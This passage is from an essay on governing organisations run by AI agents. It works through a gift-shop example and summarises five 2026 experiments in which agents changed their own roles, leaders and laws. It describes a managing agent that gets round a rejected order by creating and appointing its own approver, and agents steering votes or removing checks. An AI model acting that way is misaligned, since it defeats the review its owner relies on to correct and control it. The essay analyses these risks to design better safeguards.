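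Separation of duties makes the check harder because it forbids combinations of roles. Suppose no agent may be a buyer and a reviewer at the same time. A buying agent could place an order, give up its role as buyer, become a reviewer and approve the order. To find this, software has to consider removing roles as well as adding them, and each possible assignment doubles the number of arrangements. The shop could also avoid the problem by having its software check who placed each order.

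### The agent that makes its own approver

Suppose an order takes effect only after an agent other than the one that proposed it has approved it. The shop has two further rules:

- **Create:** the managing agent may create agents and write their instructions.
- **Appoint:** the managing agent may give any agent the right to approve orders.

Each rule is reasonable on its own. The shop needs new buying agents, and it may need a replacement if the reviewing agent breaks down. But suppose the reviewing agent rejects the managing agent's $1,900 order for non-returnable candles.

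1. The managing agent creates a second reviewing agent and instructs it to approve orders quickly so that the shop doesn't run out of stock.
2. It gives the new agent the right to approve orders.
3. It submits the candle order again, and the new agent approves it.

The managing agent controlled both the proposal and the approval of the order, although the duties appear separate in the log because a different agent carried out each step. The managing agent was not necessarily trying to cheat. It may have judged that the first reviewer was too slow or too strict.

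One restriction closes this gap: only the owner may give an agent the right to approve orders.

She can prove that this works with the test Harrison and colleagues describe. She first removes herself from the matrix, because she is trusted. Only the appointment rule can add an approval right, and it now requires a right to appoint, which only she held. No rule creates a right to appoint, so the approval right can't reach another agent, however many agents the managing agent creates. Tripunitara and Li use similar reasoning in a small example, where only someone who can already read a file may let others read it, and nobody can read it at the start.

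Narrower restrictions leave gaps. If the managing agent were barred from appointing agents it had created, it could still appoint one the owner had created and tell it what to approve. A ban on creating agents would leave the same gap, and the shop would also lose its buying agents.

Under the owner's restriction, if the reviewing agent fails while she is asleep, orders stop until she appoints another. This seems a minor drawback for a gift shop with one reviewing agent, but a company that replaces hundreds of reviewing agents a day would need to let software appoint replacements from a list that people had approved.

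### Operators, reviewers and supervisors

Zhu builds a similar restriction into the whole organisation by dividing agents into three permanent groups. An agent's group determines what it can see and change. Membership doesn't depend on expertise, so a marketing specialist could belong to any of the three.

| Group | What it does | What it can see | What it can change | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
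| Operators | Carry out tasks and submit evidence | Material for the current task | Temporary working files | Approve their own work or alter anyone's rights |
| Reviewers | Decide whether to accept work or changes | The case before them, once software opens it | A great deal, within that case | Open their own cases or widen their own scope |
| Supervisors | Look for errors and missing records | Samples from all the organisation's records | Very little, though they can raise a warning or halt a task | Approve a replacement for work they have stopped |

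An operator may create temporary workers, but those workers always remain operators. If the shop's managing agent were an operator, it could create buying agents but never a reviewer.

The groups also limit each other. Suppose a supervising agent samples the shop's orders and finds that a wholesaler has charged twice for the same cards. It sends a warning with a link to the evidence. Ordinary software then opens the case for a reviewing agent, which checks both the warning and the proposed remedy. If the reviewing agent agrees, the software issues a new lease and a buying agent carries out the correction. The supervising agent can't order the remedy it prefers, and the reviewing agent can't go looking for cases.

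The example shop has no supervising agent. The owner could add one that sometimes plants a faulty order to see whether the reviewing agent catches it, a check Zhu suggests. But Zhu acknowledges that agents running on the same model can share blind spots even when they work separately. He also expects the overhead of keeping them separate to outweigh the benefits for some routine work.

Zhu requires a second approval for a major change, which may come from another reviewing agent, a fixed software check or a person. Two reviewing agents may share a blind spot, so the shop should require a person to give the second approval for any change to the rules of authority.

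### Power over the agents' configuration

Separate groups give little protection against whoever writes the agents' instructions. In *The Authority Resolution Framework* (August 2026), Shariff argues that power struggles continue in organisations that use AI agents, and that power moves to whoever controls the agents' objectives and the limits on what they may do. Shariff draws on the sociologist Max Weber's distinction between the right to give a command and the likelihood that people will obey it.

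Suppose the owner pays a technician to maintain the shop's software. The technician has no authority to buy anything, but he can edit the managing agent's instructions. He adds an instruction to prefer his cousin's wholesaler. Every order stays below $2,000, the reviewing agent finds nothing wrong with the goods, and up to $10,000 a month goes to the cousin. The shop's record of authority still looks correct because it lists who may place orders, but not who may influence the agents that place them.

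The technician may be acting honestly. He might change "buy what sells" to "avoid running out of stock" because customers have complained about empty shelves, and the shop would then hold more unsold candles. Whether or not he is honest, he has made a decision that the owner thought was hers.

Shariff proposes auditing this kind of control in the same way as other authority, as part of a broader measurement of how far an organisation's official distribution of authority differs from the real one. Representatives of the business, technical and governance sides would each have to confirm the result independently, because each can spot failures that the others can't. Shariff presents this as a research agenda and hasn't yet tested it.

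The argument seems right about agents that follow their instructions closely, but a technician who edits the managing agent's instructions still can't make the payment tool accept a $3,000 order if someone else controls that tool. The owner should therefore avoid giving one person control over both the instructions and the tool. She should also treat the agents' main instructions as rules of authority, so that each edit needs her approval and the log records who made it.

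### A vote that followed the rules

A careful procedure for changing the rules can still produce a disastrous change. Beanstalk, a blockchain organisation that ran a digital currency, gave members votes in proportion to their deposits. In April 2022, an attacker submitted a proposal to transfer the organisation's money to himself. After the required one-day wait, he borrowed about $1 billion, deposited it and gained more than two-thirds of the votes. An emergency rule let a majority that large carry out the proposal immediately. He took the money and repaid the loan in the same transaction, which lasted seconds. Beanstalk lost roughly $180 million.

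The software counted the votes correctly and enforced the waiting period. But under the rules, borrowed money counted as proof of a stake in the organisation, and nobody stopped the proposal during the day it was open to inspection. The organisation's own procedure approved the proposal, although a court could still call this theft.

This case shows that an execution delay is useless unless someone reads the proposal and has the power to stop it. It is only one case, with a human attacker and votes that anyone could buy, so we can't infer from it how often such captures happen.

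The shop would face a similar danger if its agents voted on its rules. Suppose it had five agents and a change needed a majority. The managing agent could win by creating six more and telling them how to vote. Relic's requirement of two different approvers has the same weakness if one agent can create both. Counting approvals is useful only if the person or agent seeking approval can't create the approvers, buy them or write their instructions.

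### Fixed rules and the need to correct them

The owner could prevent all of this by making some rules permanent, since nobody could then change them by capturing a vote. But she also couldn't correct a permanent rule that turned out to be a mistake. If she permanently required a particular AI model to review every order, and the company that makes the model withdrew it, the shop could never place another order.

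A better arrangement is to make rules harder to change the more they affect other rules. For the shop, it might look like this:

| What would change | Who may change it |
|---|---|
| Which buying agent handles cards | The managing agent |
| The $2,000 and $10,000 limits, the review rules and the agents' main instructions | The owner |
| Who may appoint reviewing agents, and everything in this table | The owner and her accountant, after a week's delay |

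The last row has to cover changes to the table itself. Otherwise, the managing agent could give itself control of the $2,000 limit and then raise it.

Zhu allows a special emergency identity to act within limits set beforehand, but its actions must be recorded immediately and reviewed afterwards. Beanstalk's emergency rule is a reason to keep such powers narrow. In the shop, an emergency power should only be able to stop agents or reduce their authority, so that someone who misused it might halt the shop for a day but couldn't empty the bank account.

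Zhu's design does not let agents amend the organisation's basic rules by themselves. Agents may suggest changes after an incident, but riskier decisions wait if no person is available. An agent's mistake in changing the basic rules would be unusually hard to catch, because the change might weaken the checks that would have revealed it. The shop should need to change these rules only a few times a year, so the owner can spend an hour reviewing each change. The Claude Code testers, most of whom approved a dangerous command, faced a stream of prompts. If the owner reviewed as badly as they did, requiring approval might add delay without adding much safety.

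### Who checks the owner

All these arrangements rely on the owner. The proof about approval rights excludes her from the matrix, so it doesn't cover cases where a thief takes over her account or she gives her login to an agent to save time. She might also raise a limit in a hurry before the holidays and forget to lower it.

Her accountant's approval protects against some of this. He should have to agree before anyone loosens the rules about who appoints reviewers, but the owner should be able to tighten any rule or stop every agent without him. If he is away or unreasonable, the shop keeps its existing limits, which is inconvenient but seldom dangerous. He needs his own login, and he should get the proposed change directly from the shop's software.

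Two people who must both approve a change could still make a bad decision together, and adding a third would only raise the question of who checks all three. The remaining checks come from outsiders such as tax inspectors, lenders and courts, who mostly act after the damage is done. Relying on them may be acceptable when a sole owner is risking her own money. A company with employees, creditors or minority shareholders has a stronger reason to require a second person's approval, because the people who control the agents could lose other people's money as well as their own.

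## What happened when agents redesigned their own organisations

The owner's table of who may change which rules rests mostly on argument, but five experiments from 2026 provide some evidence. Researchers let agents change their own roles, leaders or laws and measured the results. Giving agents total freedom seldom worked best, and the researchers measured output much more carefully than control.

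### Teams that changed their leader

In *Evolve Together, Fall into Place*, Hwang, Choi and Lee (2026) built teams of agents that researched questions on the web, worked on large codebases or answered numerical questions from documents. In each team, a "chairman" agent received the task, called on the others and submitted the answer. Between batches of tasks, agents updated their own skills or memories, and the team could add or remove roles, rewrite prompts and edit a constitution of team-wide rules.

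The researchers compared four ways of deciding on team changes:

- Every agent could make proposals, and the team kept them all.
- Agents reviewed each other's proposals, and the team dropped any with more opposition than support.
- The chairman decided alone.
- The chairman decided after hearing reviews, but the best-scoring agent then became the next chairman.

In every team, no proposal could remove the chairman, and each round allowed at most two role changes and two sets of edits. In early runs without this cap, teams of six grew to as many as 17. Each round's changes were then reversed if the revised team did clearly worse than the current one on a test of 20 separate problems. If the current team solved ten, for example, the changes were reversed only if the revised team solved eight or fewer. By these thresholds, a team could slide from ten correct answers to six over four rounds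 without a reversal, because each test compared it only with the previous version.

Keeping every proposal raised the success rate by more than 4.3 percentage points in only four of 27 settings and lowered it in 11. The best result came from the rotating chair. A web research team with one strong model and three weak ones went from 48.3% to 74.2%, while the strong model trained alone reached 49.2%. The team improved largely by using fewer of its members. A weak agent held the chair at first and passed subtasks to the strong one. Once the strong agent took over, it did most of the work itself, and the average number of model calls per task fell from 46.8 to 19.4.

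But the rotating chair could promote the wrong agent. One coding team of weak models created a verifier, which became chairman because it had a perfect score on a single problem. The team's success rate fell from 52.9% before any changes to 28.3% at the end. Of the 12 changes of chairman that depended on task scores, five were based on three tasks or fewer. Requiring a minimum number of tasks would have prevented these five, but the experiment had no such rule, and the 20-problem test didn't cover changes of chairman.

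### Laws that agents wrote and voted on

In *Evolve Together*, agents mostly changed how they divided up work. The agents in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) had power over each other's survival. Five agents shared a simulated fishery for up to 12 rounds, and each needed seven units of fish a round. In each round, an agent could propose a law as a short computer program. A law could set catch limits and penalties, move money or expel members. If a majority voted for a law, software ran it in every later round.

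Agents couldn't change the voting rule or the physical limits of the simulation. Software rejected laws that created money from nothing or left the fishery with no members. A run counted as a success if it lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved, even if the agents had expelled some members.

When fish were plentiful, 75.0% of runs with lawmaking succeeded, compared with 52.5% without it. The difference was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for running several tests. When the lake could feed only four agents, 2.5% of runs succeeded with lawmaking and none succeeded without it.

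That 2.5% was one run out of 40, in which the agents voted 3–2 for a law that expelled four of the five members, including the law's author. The law was described as a "fair lottery", but its code ranked members by how long they had been in the game.

### What the voters saw

Before each vote, software tested the law on a copy of the current fishery. Voters saw the law's name and author, a one-sentence summary written by the same AI model, and a list of what would change immediately. They didn't see the code. If a law expelled Kate immediately, the list included the line "Kate: REMOVED from the game". But if a law expelled someone only once fish stocks fell below a certain level, and they hadn't yet, the list showed no removal. Across the versions of the experiment with voting, agents proposed 214 such laws. The ballots for 143 of them listed other effects, such as new catch limits, and the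 ballots for the other 71 listed no effects.

Rehm tested whether this mattered by taking one law from the simulation and varying when it expelled someone. The immediate version, which named the victim, received 8.3% of votes, compared with 54.7% for the delayed version.

Voters supported the delayed version of the law far more than the immediate version, even though most of them noticed the delayed removal. The summary mentioned that the law could remove agents, and two-thirds of the voters who saw it referred to the removal in their reasons. Showing voters the full code instead made them mention the removal more often. It also cut support for the delayed version from 74.3% to 35.4% and for the immediate version from 12.3% to 4.2%. Telling voters who the future victim would be brought support for the delayed version down to 32.6%, still well above support for the immediate one.

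The same weakness could affect the owner's previews in the example shop. Suppose the managing agent proposes that orders below $500 skip review whenever the reviewing agent has a backlog of 50 orders. If there is no backlog today, a test on the shop's current state will show no effect. The software should test the rule in several imagined situations, including a backlog, and show the owner which orders would go unchecked in each. Rehm's voters were AI models, so the experiment doesn't show how much a better preview would help a person.

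Adding a short note to the prompt had an even larger effect. When food was scarce, voters accepted their own removal 34% of the time. A note about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and one about self-interest cut it to 2.5%. Whoever writes the voters' instructions may therefore have more influence over the result than any voter, much as the shop's technician could steer purchases without having the authority to buy.

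### Rules from inside and outside the group

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared rules that agents voted on with rules that an automated search had found beforehand. Six agents played one of three games: gathering resources on a grid, contributing to a shared pool, or trading. In the voting groups, agents began without rules and could propose amendments every ten turns, and a majority vote was needed to pass them. In the other groups, the rules found by the search stayed fixed. In all groups, an overseer removed the lowest-performing agent at regular intervals, and a score rewarded productivity and survival and penalised harm.

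The searched rules did better on the grid and in the pool game, but neither kind of rule helped with trading. In the pool game, each agent received ten tokens a round and chose how many to contribute. The game multiplied the pool by 1.5 and divided it equally among the agents. The search produced rules telling agents to contribute all ten tokens and to pay one token to punish anyone who gave less.

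The researchers then lowered the multiplier without changing the rules the search had found. At 0.75, the pool lost a quarter of whatever the agents contributed, but the rules still called for them to contribute everything.

| Pool multiplier | No rules | Rules agents voted on | Rules from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

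Niranjani and colleagues also report that no voting group in 30 runs proposed punishment, and they suggest that self-governing agents are reluctant to penalise their own members. The evidence is limited because only ten of those runs used the pool game, where agents could pay to punish each other. The finding also covers only punishment that costs the punisher something, since one voting group's rule was a 5% penalty for low contributions. Rehm's agents did propose harsh measures, but usually voted down any that named a victim. Both results are reasons not to let the shop's buying agents vote on whether to keep the reviewing agent.

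### Choosing roles and replacing staff

Dochkina let agents invent a role for each task without needing approval, but kept the mission and the method of coordination fixed. A separate language model scored the work for accuracy, completeness, coherence and usefulness, on a scale from 0.25 to 1.

| Method | How eight agents chose roles | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | Each read the finished work of earlier agents, then chose a role or sat out | 0.724 |
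| Coordinator | One agent assigned the roles | 0.640 |
| Announced intentions | All stated their plans, then chose | 0.510 |
| Near-total autonomy | All chose at once, seeing only roles from past tasks | 0.503 |

With 16 agents and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the fixed order again scored higher than the coordinator, 0.875 to 0.767. In another comparison, Claude scored slightly higher when it chose its own roles than when they were fixed, but the open model GLM-5 scored lower, at 0.519 compared with 0.574.

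OneManCompany, which Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Skills to Talent*, also lets an organisation replace its staff. A human chief executive sets the goal. If the team lacks a skill, a human-resources agent searches a market of ready-made agents and gives the chief executive a shortlist to approve. The human-resources agent also reviews each agent every three projects. An agent that fails three reviews in a row goes on an improvement plan, and is removed automatically if it fails once more.

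A person approves hiring but not dismissal, so the shop could lose its reviewing agent without the owner's consent if it used this system. Managing agents also review finished projects and write new working procedures, which the system adds to later agents' instructions. A supervisor must still accept each piece of work before others can build on it, and the system still pauses when it exceeds its budget.

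OneManCompany had an 84.67% success rate on 50 software projects, compared with 69.19% for the best rival system. The projects cost it $345.59 in total, or about $6.91 each.

### The five experiments compared

| Study | What agents could change | Who approved | What stayed fixed | Measure of success | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | Roles, prompts, constitution and sometimes the chairman | Members, the chairman or nobody | Limit on changes; test on 20 problems | Tasks solved | 48.3% to 74.2% in the best case |
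| Rehm | Catch limits, money, penalties and membership | Majority of agents | Voting rule; physical limits | 12 rounds without starvation | 75.0% with lawmaking, 52.5% without, when fish were plentiful |
| Niranjani and colleagues | Rules of conduct | Majority of agents | The game; the overseer | Productivity, survival and harm | Searched rules won until the incentives changed |
| Dochkina | Own role and whether to take part | Nobody | Mission; coordination method | Language model's score | 0.724 with a fixed order, 0.503 with near-total autonomy |
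| Yu and colleagues | Staff, plans and working procedures | A person for hiring; agents or software for most other changes | Review of finished work; budget | Success on software projects | 84.67%, compared with 69.19% for the best rival |

### Where the gains came from

Wang's simulations showed that an organisation can improve after a change without the change being the cause. None of these five experiments fully rules out other explanations.

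Rehm's experiment is the clearest evidence that extra computation can matter more than new powers. When fish were scarce, letting agents reason longer before proposing and voting raised the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%. Starting with 100 units in a shared treasury had the same effect, mostly because agents shared the reserve instead of expelling anyone. Replacing the vote with one agent that could pass laws raised the success rate only to 15%.

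In *Evolve Together*, the best web team used fewer model calls per task than before, so extra computation while answering can't explain its gain. But each test of a team change took 40 additional sessions, which the agent trained alone didn't need. Hwang and colleagues report that a suitable way of deciding which proposals to keep beat keeping them all in 24 of 27 settings, but they picked the best of three ways after seeing the scores, which makes the results look better. The difference was statistically significant in only seven settings. They also trained each team only once, so luck during training could explain some of the differences.

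The automated search in *Internal vs. External* had 30 rounds to improve its rules before the games began, while voting groups started from scratch in every run. Longer deliberation might have narrowed the gap.

Dochkina's methods needed similar numbers of model calls, except the one in which agents announced their intentions, but they gave agents different information. Agents in the fixed order could read each other's finished work, while those with near-total autonomy couldn't see what the others were doing. This lack of information may partly explain the poor result for autonomy. Dochkina also used invented tasks and had a language model judge the answers, and that model might prefer longer ones.

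OneManCompany's result provides the least evidence about reorganisation. The system hired its three specialists at the start of the first project, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't separately measured the effects of reviews and other self-improvement. Its success could come from newer models, supervisors sending work back, or the money it spent. The rival scores came from the benchmark's own report, which gave no costs, so the systems' spending can't be compared. Relic's comparison at equal token use is a better test of whether an organisation's rules are worth having.

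### Nobody measured the loss of human control

None of the five experiments measured whether people could still understand, correct or stop an organisation after it had changed itself. In four of them, no human principal took part in the decisions. OneManCompany had a human chief executive, but Yu and colleagues didn't measure how well that person judged candidates or noticed bad changes to procedures. The earlier comparison of AI teams with single agents scored ethics as well as business results, but it didn't test human control either.

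Output scores can also hide drastic changes. Rehm's fishery counted as a success after it had expelled four of its five members. In the web team that reached 74.2%, one agent took over most of the work. That was efficient, but if one agent did the same in the shop and also reviewed its own orders, the shop would lose a check.

In a better experiment, researchers would plant faulty orders before and after a reorganisation and record how many the owner found. They could also time how long she took to stop every agent, and ask her who had approved a particular purchase. If the organisation completed more tasks but did worse on these measures, she would have lost some control in exchange for the extra output.

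### Should agents reorganise freely?

The best argument for letting agents reorganise is that an owner may design the organisation badly. Hwang and colleagues gave their web team a weak chairman, and the team did much better once its strongest member took over. Conditions also change. In the pool game, after contributions began to destroy value, the rules that agents voted on suited the game better than the rules found by search. An owner who reserves every such decision for herself may keep a poor arrangement for months.

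The argument against total freedom is that the successful organisations relied on limits that agents hadn't chosen, such as a fixed order of work or a supervisor's review. Teams that could keep every proposal seldom improved much. Agents also promoted leaders based on tiny samples, and their votes depended heavily on what the ballot named and how the prompt was worded. More capable models may make better choices, but capability alone wouldn't stop an organisation from removing checks that people rely on.

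These results give the most support to letting agents decide how to divide work. The shop's managing agent could reasonably move greeting cards to whichever buying agent has the better record, provided the record covers enough orders. The results give much less support to letting agents choose their own reviewers or change the test used to judge them, since in most of the experiments the agents could not change the tests.

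Niranjani and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by using an automated search to find the first set of rules and then letting agents amend them, but they haven't tested this. In the shop, the owner could approve the first set and let agents propose amendments, but the search should also test the rules in bad months, when sales fall or a wholesaler stops accepting returns. Otherwise the shop might start with rules that work only in good months and rely on its agents to notice when those rules stop working.
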